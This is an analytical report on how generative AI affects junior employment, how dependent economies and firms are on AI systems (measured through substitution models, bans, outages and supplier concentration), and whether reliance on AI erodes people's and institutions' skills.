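Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference, but adjusting for education cuts the gap by half or more. With all three adjustments, the estimate of the remaining gap is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. How much this weakens the evidence for an AI effect depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, the adjustment correctly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But it removes part of AI's own effect if AI is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right, so 18 and 9 points are better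 read as two ends of a range.

Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to other jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as office work survived the lockdowns better. It has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022, around when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 came afterwards. The dashboard also cites an earlier update of the study, in which the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of adjustments. The decline before then probably had other causes.

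The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which are larger than the average American firm. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, where it was not distinguishable from zero. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial firms, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, but differ on education, health and public administration, where the household survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the *most* exposed jobs. A change in the survey's population weights explains some of this difference. Young people whom banks and consultancies no longer hire may also have found similar work in hospitals and government offices.

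### The null result from Yale

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measured how far the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found no disruption across the whole labour market. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that large-scale automation should have left fewer people in the jobs at greatest risk. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but had begun to do so before AI was widely used. The Budget Lab's two studies in 2026 also found no clear link between exposure to AI and total employment, and one of them controlled for other differences between more and less exposed occupations.

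This result is compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford sample, and about 57% of young workers were in the two most exposed groups, so those jobs made up roughly 4.2% of the total. An 11% fall in those jobs removes less than half a percent of all employment over three and a half years, which is too small for any measure of the whole labour market to distinguish from ordinary movement between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no widespread job losses. When they tried to repeat their analysis with the monthly household survey that the Budget Lab uses, they found too few young people in each occupation to produce stable estimates.

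The Yale result is evidence against the more dramatic forecasts of mass unemployment, at least for the period it covers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* goes further and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right for claims that AI caused the harm, but ADP's records do show that young people's employment fell at its customers, whatever the cause.

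### Did the firms that adopted AI hire fewer people?

Unlike the American payroll data, the Danish study links people's answers about AI to government records of their pay and working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. The estimated effect depends only on the difference between the groups, so if pay rises by 6% in both, the estimate is zero whether 6% is good or bad. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours up to December 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

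They also found that early-career employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, much as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not reduced early-career employment more than other workplaces, even when they also supplied the tools and training. This makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI, because if firms were replacing junior workers with AI, the decline should be larger where its use is encouraged.

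Four in ten workers had used chatbots even where their employer had not encouraged it, so the study compares more use with less use. A firm may also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work in a few years, well before it buys any. The Danish records end 18 months before the latest American ones.

By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, in an American study that the Stanford lab summarises, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that had adopted AI, compared with firms that hadn't. They identified adopters by their job adverts for people to build AI into the business. Such a firm has decided to reorganise its work, which is a much bigger step than encouraging staff to try a chatbot. Both findings could be correct if only reorganisation reduces junior hiring.

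### The remote-work explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Remote work makes newcomers harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms whose staff work from home have less reason to hire inexperienced people. Remote work spread shortly before generative AI did, and in largely the same jobs. The rank correlation between occupations' exposure to remote work and to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians are near the bottom.

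Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, taken separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than others with a similar mix of occupations.

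The timing also supports their account. The junior share of hiring started to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, as the economist David Deming stresses in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning. Deming suggests that remote work may have led to the use of AI by turning routine office tasks into digital packages that a machine could later take over. If so, it would be a mistake to divide the decline neatly between remote work and AI.

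In response, Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after accounting for remote work, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the data. Lambert and Schindler identify hires from online résumés and classify them as junior or senior by position and work history. The payroll study classifies them by age, so it could count a 24-year-old team leader as junior when the résumé data would count the same person as senior.

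### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The effects of AI and remote work are easiest to tell apart in jobs that are exposed to one but not the other. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are quite exposed to AI but mostly can't work from home. In the payroll data, young people's employment has grown more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, even among jobs that can't be done remotely. Remote work alone can't easily explain this, although tellers may have lost work to online banking rather than AI.

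Data from 2027 and 2028 will also help distinguish the effect of AI from that of remote work. Suppose that firms cut junior hiring once, in late 2022, and then held it at the lower level. The number of employees aged 22 to 25 would keep falling for about four years, until everyone hired at the old rate had grown out of the age group, and would then level off. The widening gap up to June 2026 is therefore consistent with a single shock from remote work or anything else. If the gap continued to widen through 2027 and 2028, firms would have to be cutting junior hiring further. That would fit a technology whose use is still growing much better than it would fit a change in office habits years earlier.

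It would be even better to have records that link each firm's AI use and remote-work policy to the ages and occupations of its staff. ADP's data can't currently provide this because the firms are anonymous, so researchers can't match them with outside information on which firms use AI. Researchers could repeat the Danish study with records up to 2026. A register of all employees by age and occupation, updated every few months, would also show whether the missing young workers had gone to employers outside the ADP sample, including new and very small firms.

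### From use to dependence

None of these sources measures dependence directly. An accountant who saves an hour a week with a chatbot would lose only that hour if the chatbot disappeared, whereas the payroll firm could miss a payday. Employment figures are also hard to interpret. A firm may hire fewer juniors because AI does their work, because its experienced staff now get more done, or because sales are poor. Only the first reason would make it dependent on the system.

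To measure dependence as well as use, a statistical office would need to know how often people check or overrule a system's work, and how many of them could take over that work. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that a firm can use AI tools without delegating any economically meaningful decision to them. They note that globally comparable data on delegated tasks, the cost of model errors and human overrides don't yet exist. Surveys by financial supervisors provide some of this information for banks and insurers.

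Data are also missing on spending by unsupervised agents, a metric that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. Suppose the payroll firm lets an agent spend up to $5,000 a month on software and temporary staff. The bank's record shows that the firm paid, but may not show whether a person chose the supplier. Payment companies could label agents' purchases, but someone would still have to define "unsupervised", because a manager who approves 200 purchases with one click has supervised them only nominally. An official series would need a rule for such cases from the start, or it would soon have a break like the one in the Census Bureau's survey.

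## How much would be lost if the systems were withdrawn?

Dependence is the difference between what an economy produces with its automated systems and what it would produce over the same period without them. If the systems stop for *T* days, it is

*D*(*T*) = the sum, over days 1 to *T*, of (output with the systems − output without them)

Nobody can observe output with and without the systems on the same day, so economists estimate output without them from a model of production, or study occasions when people lost access to a system.

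The loss depends on when the system fails and what could replace it. The payroll firm would hardly notice if its AI system failed for a day in the middle of the month, but a failure on payday would hold up $2 million in wages. The delay would be shorter if the firm could switch to another company's system that afternoon. Even in the worst case the wages would be paid eventually, and the lost output would be the work that staff didn't do while they chased their pay.

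Dependence is also different from benefit. The system saves the firm $180,000 a year compared with never having bought it and employing four clerks instead. The firm's dependence is measured by how much it would lose if the system were withdrawn after it had let the clerks go. That loss can grow for years while the annual saving stays the same.

### How a 5% input can cost 31% of output

Economists often model this kind of loss with a production function that has a *constant elasticity of substitution*. In its simplest form:

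*Y* = [*s*·*x*^ρ + (1 − *s*)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *Y* is output as a fraction of its normal level, *s* is AI's share of total costs, and *x* is the fraction of the AI input that remains. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily firms can replace AI with other inputs, such as staff or older software. If AI becomes 1% more expensive relative to those inputs, the ratio of AI to other inputs that firms use falls by σ%. The other inputs stay at their normal level.

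Suppose that AI accounts for 5% of costs (an invented figure, since national accounts don't record one) and that 90% of it disappears, so *x* is 0.1. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.05 × 0.316 + 0.95)² = 0.933, a loss of 6.7%. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) = 0.69, a loss of 31%. The table gives the loss of output for other cuts. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *x*^*s*.

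| AI input lost | Cost share × cut | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 10.9% | 31% |
| 100% | 5% | 9.75% | 100% | 100% |

The total loss in the bottom row is implausible for AI models as a whole. The formula makes production without AI impossible at any σ of 1 or below, yet the world economy ran without generative AI until a few years ago. A total loss fairly describes narrower cases, such as a payroll run on a day when nobody at the firm can do one by hand.

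The second column uses the rule of thumb that many economists would try first. It comes from Hulten's theorem, under which a small shock to one industry in an efficient economy changes total output in proportion to that industry's sales as a share of GDP. The rule works for a 1% cut whatever σ is, but for a 90% cut it gives 4.5%, which is much too low if AI is hard to replace.

The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to large shocks in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). Their correction almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, they compare American electricity production with Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 3% of GDP, so the two matter equally under Hulten's theorem, but a large loss of electricity would surely do far more damage. They also expect a fall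 in electricity production to do much more harm than an equal rise would do good.

The formula above shows why the correction can be so large. When σ is 0.5 and AI becomes scarce, its price rises proportionately more than its quantity falls, so its share of costs climbs from 5% to 34% by the time 90% of it has been withdrawn. The next 1% cut then costs about 0.34% of output, compared with 0.05% at the start. When σ is 2, buyers move to other inputs, and the same withdrawal reduces the share to 1.6%. A statistical office that tracked spending on AI in normal times couldn't distinguish the two cases, because the share would be 5% in both.

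### Why the loss shrinks with time

σ is not a fixed property of a technology, because people find substitutes if they have time to look. On the first day of a failure, the payroll firm can only wait or copy last month's payments. Within a week it might hire two temporary clerks, and within three months it could move to another supplier and check the new system's results.

Suppose a 90% cut lasts a year, and σ is 0.5 in the first month, 1 in the next two months and 2 in the remaining nine. The loss is 31% in the first month, 10.9% in each of the next two and 6.7% in each of the remaining nine, which averages 9.4% over the year. More than a quarter of the year's loss falls in the first month. If σ stayed at 0.5, the loss would be 31% for the whole year.

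Substitution is therefore hardest during short failures, but they end before the losses can add up. Losing 31% of output for a single day reduces the year's output by less than 0.1%. Long failures give people time to adapt, provided that somebody still knows how to do the work. If skills fade over years of normal use, σ will start lower and rise more slowly, and the firm's accounts will not show this until the system fails.

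### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Real withdrawals can test these ideas. The one that economists have studied most closely began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April. Two research teams used the ban to study software developers and reached different conclusions. They chose developers because GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, records the time of every public contribution.

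In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They measured how activity in Italy changed between the last four working days of March that they could match and the first four working days of the ban, then subtracted the change in the other countries. The ban had no systematic effect on the total output of experienced developers, although they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers did more without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work also improved, but the effect then shrank.

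In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four afterwards. They combined new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes into one measure of productivity, which fell by 6.4% when developers lost ChatGPT. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. The productivity losses were largest among novices, the group that had done better in the first study.

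Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the length of the studies. Software projects go through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, and four days may be too short to show the effect of losing a tool. This is plausible, particularly since the novices' gain was already shrinking by the third day. But in the longer study, anything else that slowed Italian developers that month, and not French or Portuguese ones, would look like an effect of the ban. The two teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything of a given kind on a given day, so a developer who went from ten contributions a day to eight would show no change.

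Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices gained from the ban because ChatGPT had been making mistakes they couldn't spot. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Developers now use far better systems and hand over much more of their work, so neither result is a good guide to how much they would lose under a ban today.

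The ban was also only a partial withdrawal. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working, as did early versions of Claude and Google's Bard. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians quickly turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to get around the block. Bonabi and colleagues checked for workarounds and concluded that they made little difference to the results.

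The Italian case illustrates the problem with cost shares. ChatGPT was free or very cheap, so its share of a developer's costs was close to zero, and the rule of thumb from Hulten's theorem would imply almost no loss. If the 6.4% figure is right, the loss was many times larger than the rule implies.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A more recent withdrawal came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model three days after its release on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable the model for every customer but keep its other models running. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July, when Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after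 a two-week government standoff* (2026) described a "fragile truce" between the company and the government.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to study 297 developers who had taken up Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, but never Fable 5, by counting the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that projects accepted within a week.

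The developers switched to Opus 4.8 almost at once when Fable 5 was suspended. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of their labelled pull requests before the suspension. During it, Fable 5 appeared in under 1% and Opus 4.8 in 75%. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of accepted changes by only 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers also did not slow down, opening 4.8 pull requests per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

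The acceptance rate isn't a sensitive measure, though. It was already about 93% before the release, so a better model had little room to raise it. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who proposed the change also accepted it 95% of the time, so a merge mostly means that one person considered the work finished. The main estimate also covers only about 7% of the developers' pull requests during the suspension, because few of those requests named a model. When Hua included every pull request and weighted developers equally, the effect was 3.6 points, the only estimate distinguishable from zero.

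Even a perfect measure would have shown little dependence in this case, because three days is too short for a firm to reorganise around a model. The developers also had a close substitute from the same company, so σ between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was very high. Hua's result is good evidence that most programmers lose little when the newest model is withdrawn, but it can't show what they would lose if every Anthropic model, or every coding agent, stopped.

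### What people do when the systems stop

Service outages are closer to a full withdrawal for the people they affect, but most end within hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) studied financial markets during ChatGPT outages. They found robust links between outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices, according to *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) by the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators. These links suggest that some investors use ChatGPT when they trade. They don't measure lost output, since an investor who can't use it during an outage may simply trade later.

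Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without any language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some participants postponed tasks until the study was over, or abandoned them. Others accepted lower standards, such as a less polished email to a professor. An English tutor rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took so long. Participants also turned to colleagues, whose help some found better than the model's, and several felt they understood their work more clearly.

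Six of the ten participants were students, and Oh and colleagues didn't measure output, so their study can't be used to estimate the size of the loss. It does show two ways a short test can mislead. If people catch up the following week, a drop in output during the test overstates the lasting loss. If they keep up by working late or lowering their standards, measured output barely changes, and the test doesn't capture the extra hours or lower quality.

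The people who depend most on the systems may also stay out of such tests. One undergraduate said she would have refused to take part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A voluntary trial would therefore miss the weeks when she would find it hardest to go without ChatGPT.

Employers or governments could get better figures by deliberately switching systems off in randomly chosen offices for different lengths of time, and measuring quality and overtime as well as output. The results would also give an estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs. For example, if AI made up 5% of an office's costs and cutting its use by 90% reduced output by 15.5%, σ would be about 0.75. Repeating the test for a day, a week and a month would show how fast σ rises. No such programme seems to exist, and it would be unsafe for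 services such as emergency dispatch.

### When many firms share a supplier

An office that loses its AI system can ask another office for help, unless both have lost it. Oh and colleagues note that in November 2025 a failure at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. A firm's backup chatbot would not have helped if it also ran through Cloudflare.

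Financial regulators have gone furthest in working out how to track this risk. The Financial Stability Board proposes indicators under several headings, of which these are the most useful for measuring dependence:

| Criterion | What it means | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Whether losing the service could threaten a firm's survival, its essential operations or its legal duties | Registers of critical AI services; AI services named in firms' recovery plans |
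| Concentration | How far firms rely on the same few suppliers | Number of critical services that rest on one supplier or closely connected suppliers; market shares; exposure to AI services from particular countries |
| Substitutability | How easily a firm could switch | Cost and time of switching; relative price and performance of rival services; number of competitors |

These indicators fit the formula fairly well. Substitutability corresponds to σ, and concentration affects how far *x* would fall if one company failed. Criticality is closest to the loss itself. The indicator for particular countries would have seemed minor until the June 2026 order against Fable 5 showed that one government can withdraw a model from users everywhere.

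Regulators collect little of this so far. In early 2025 the Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on whether financial firms use AI. Only a few assessed how critical the services were, mostly by asking the firms, and the Board found little evidence that anyone was examining substitutability in depth. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often.

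Several problems make the existing data hard to use. Authorities define AI differently, and firms that adapt a bought model may report it as a supplier's product or as their own. Many surveys are voluntary, so the firms that answer may not be typical. AI companies mostly fall outside financial regulators' powers. The Board also doubts that surveys alone can establish how critical a system is, because that takes detailed knowledge of how the system fits into a firm's operations.

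The clearest data are British, although they date from 2024. Outside companies had implemented 33% of financial firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three suppliers made up 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18%, and three cloud companies accounted for about three quarters of cloud use. Firms rated only about 16% of the externally implemented uses as highly material. By the firms' own account, reliance on shared suppliers was growing fast, but mostly for work they could do without for a while.

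### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny suppliers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. A market split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four suppliers has an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Now suppose that the suppliers with 30% and 10% both run their models in data centres that belong to the largest supplier. If those data centres fail, 80% of the market loses service at once. Counting the three companies as one gives an index of 6,400 + 400 = 6,800. Customers would still see four brands, and an index based on sales would still be 3,000.

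The difference matters more than the index suggests. With AI at 5% of costs and σ at 0.5, losing 40% of the AI input would reduce output by 3.2%, while losing 80% would reduce it by 16.7%, about five times as much. With σ at 2, the loss would rise only from 2.2% to 5.5%. These figures assume that users share the remaining AI. In a real outage, some firms would lose all their AI and others none, so the total loss could be larger until the affected firms found a new supplier.

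To calculate the second index, a regulator has to know who relies on whom. The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, computing infrastructure, training data, models and applications, and considers chips the most concentrated layer. Failures in these layers would take effect at different speeds. If the main chip maker stopped production, existing data centres would keep running, and the shortage would build up over months or years, but a cloud failure can stop a bank's chatbot within minutes. A single index for the whole chain would hide this difference, so it makes more sense to calculate one for each layer.

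Market shares also don't reflect what customers use a system for. A supplier with 3% of the market could run the payments of every small bank in a country. The Board's count of critical services per supplier would show this, if regulators had the registers needed to calculate it.

Firms can reduce their exposure by keeping a model with public parameters on their own computers, where neither a cloud failure nor a supplier's decision can shut it down. The Board notes that such models can reduce reliance on particular suppliers, but also that large technology companies increasingly sell chips, cloud services and models as a package, which makes it harder to leave a supplier. Adding suppliers also helps only up to a point, because a firm with too many may struggle to manage the complexity.

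### The comparison with electricity

Deep dependence can be widely acceptable, as it is with electricity. If electricity makes up 3% of costs and σ is 0.5, the formula gives a 21% loss of output for a 90% cut in supply. The true loss in the first few days of a national blackout could well be higher. Societies keep generators in hospitals, build spare capacity and expect governments to hold the network's operators to account, but few people conclude that societies should use less electricity.

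One can reasonably doubt that dependence on AI means a loss of human influence, because people depend almost completely on the electricity grid and it hasn't taken decisions away from them. By the same reasoning, a high estimate of dependence on AI would be a reason to add backup systems and suppliers, but would be little evidence of who is in charge.

The comparison with electricity is weaker in two respects. Electricity is the same from any power station, so the network can replace a failed plant without customers noticing, but a payroll firm that changes AI systems has to check that the new one applies its overtime rules correctly. Electricity also doesn't influence the decisions people make while using it, whereas an AI system that interprets bonus rules affects people's pay even when it works perfectly.

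## Are people and organisations losing the ability to do the work themselves?

A second supplier doesn't help the payroll firm if both suppliers fail at once, or if the system underpays the night shift and nobody notices. In those cases the firm has to rely on its own ability to do the work.

People and organisations can lose the ability to do the work in three ways. A clerk who moved to sales forgets the overtime rules because she no longer applies them. A recruit never learns them because the system has always calculated overtime. The firm loses the means to do the work when it leaves the clerks' posts unfilled, stops updating the manual or deletes the old spreadsheets. A few weeks of practice may bring back a faded skill, but someone who never had it needs full training, which requires a teacher and an up-to-date manual.

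### Do unused skills fade?

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctors who perform it, called endoscopists, look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma is a standard measure of their performance.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet the share of these unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell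 from 28.4% (of 795) to 22.4% (of 648). The margin of error on this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The centres also became busier during the study. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The results *with* AI also support his caution. Those examinations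 found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the old unaided rate too, although the difference could be chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower the rates both with and without AI. The Polish result is therefore good evidence that doctors performed worse without AI, but weaker evidence that they had lost skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such drop in a Norwegian trial. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first period and 27.2% in the last. The margin of error includes odds of finding one up to 24% lower, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely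 but a smaller one is possible.

Both results could be correct, because the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed. Routine use of AI might make doctors less watchful only for tiny growths. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only the Polish study.

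Aviation has faced this question for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most of the pilots' skill at controlling the aircraft by hand remained, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. These skills seem to have faded, although nobody had tested the same pilots before they got used to automation. If the same pattern holds for office work, a former payroll clerk would lose the ability to notice a wrong total long before she forgot how to enter the hours.

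### Are newcomers failing to learn?

The evidence on newcomers is stronger, because researchers can assign beginners at random to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, the chatbot group averaged about 50% and the others about 65%, and the chatbot saved only about two minutes out of 25. Because Trio was new to all the participants, the lower scores clearly reflect a failure to learn a skill rather than the loss of one.

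How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered more than whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In the three where people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, they ranged from 24% to 39%. But the comparison covers only 26 people across the six patterns. They also chose how to use the chatbot, so the better learners may have been more likely to use it in ways that kept them thinking.

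*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested people on fractions, a skill most adults already have. In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 problems with or without GPT-5 and then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, and the control group solved 74%. Part of this gap arose because the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, probably because GPT-5 helped weaker participants solve enough problems to stay in. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, instead screened participants with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group.

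Adults don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments don't show that people lost a skill or failed to learn a new one. The control group had just had more practice, and the AI group may have been less willing to try. In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mostly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

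*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that participants who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they lost it, and that they asked more often when help was easy to get. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving users feedback on their thinking can make them less likely to take answers from the AI. Getting them to do better on their own than people who never had AI is a further challenge.

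Results from colonoscopy are more encouraging. The seven less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, and the first and last figures didn't differ after adjustment. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it, though the study included only six doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called a further study of AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal". One plausible reason for the difference is that the colonoscopy system marks a spot on the screen while the doctor still does the whole examination, whereas a chatbot can provide the finished answer.

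None of this shows how much skill whole professions are failing to acquire. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the "stock–formation gap". Records of AI use cover millions of people but mostly reflect how they apply skills they already have, while experiments that measure learning are small and short. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale. Any lasting cut in junior hiring, whatever its cause, would add to any loss of skill, because people who never enter a trade can't learn it on the job.

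### What do organisations forget?

An organisation can lose the ability to do a task even if none of its employees forgets anything. Suppose the payroll firm's night-shift bonus depends on a 2019 agreement that only one clerk ever understood. After she retires, the AI system keeps applying the rule, but nobody can tell whether it does so correctly.

AI may also lead firms to write down knowledge that their staff had kept in their heads. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft and found that they were recording their unwritten knowledge as instructions and standards for AI agents. People who later take over the work could read these too. However, the evidence is self-reported and comes from a single company, which sells AI tools. Written instructions also preserve the ability to do the work only if someone checks from time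 to time that they still apply.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put a number on institutional forgetting. The paper imagines governments that have AI systems able to match people at most work. They concentrate on visible crises, leave more and more decisions to AI, and lose the staff who could have questioned it. Its central equation is:

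*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − δ*D*ₜ − α*U*ₜ)

*C* is the institution's capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends, and *D* is the share of decisions it delegates. *U* is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly rate of loss from delegation, at 8% and α, the yearly rate of loss from disuse, at 9%. Once capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution will pay, and the loss becomes irreversible.

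The table compares Sahoo's results with plain compound decline, assuming the institution delegates everything and ignoring disuse. At 8% a year, for example, capacity halves in about 8 years (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.5).

| Yearly loss (δ) | Sahoo's time to irreversibility | Years to fall to 50% | Years to fall to 25% | Years to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40–50 years | 23 | 46 | 76 |
| 8% | 15–20 years | 8 | 17 | 28 |
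| 15% | 8–12 years | 4 | 9 | 14 |

Depending on the rate, a government would have either two or three parliamentary terms or a whole working lifetime to respond. The threshold matters as much as the rate. Sahoo gives no number for it, but lowering it from 50% to 10% more than triples the time at any given rate. A threshold of about 25% would reproduce all three published ranges, but only without the disuse term. If capacity also went unused every year, the middle case would lose 17% a year and reach 25% in about 7 years, rather than the published 15 to 20. The published scenarios don't isolate the effect of δ either, because Sahoo raised both parameters together, with α going from 2% to 9% to 15%.

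Sahoo takes the rates from studies of other settings, and some of those studies don't support them. The source closest to 8% is a 1989 book, which Sahoo cites for the effects of privatising British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison of modern times opened in 1992. For the disuse rate, Sahoo cites "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" as evidence that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month. Sahoo also treats a measured loss of 10–15% a month in people's ability to correct AI decisions as support for a yearly rate of 10–15%, although a loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year.

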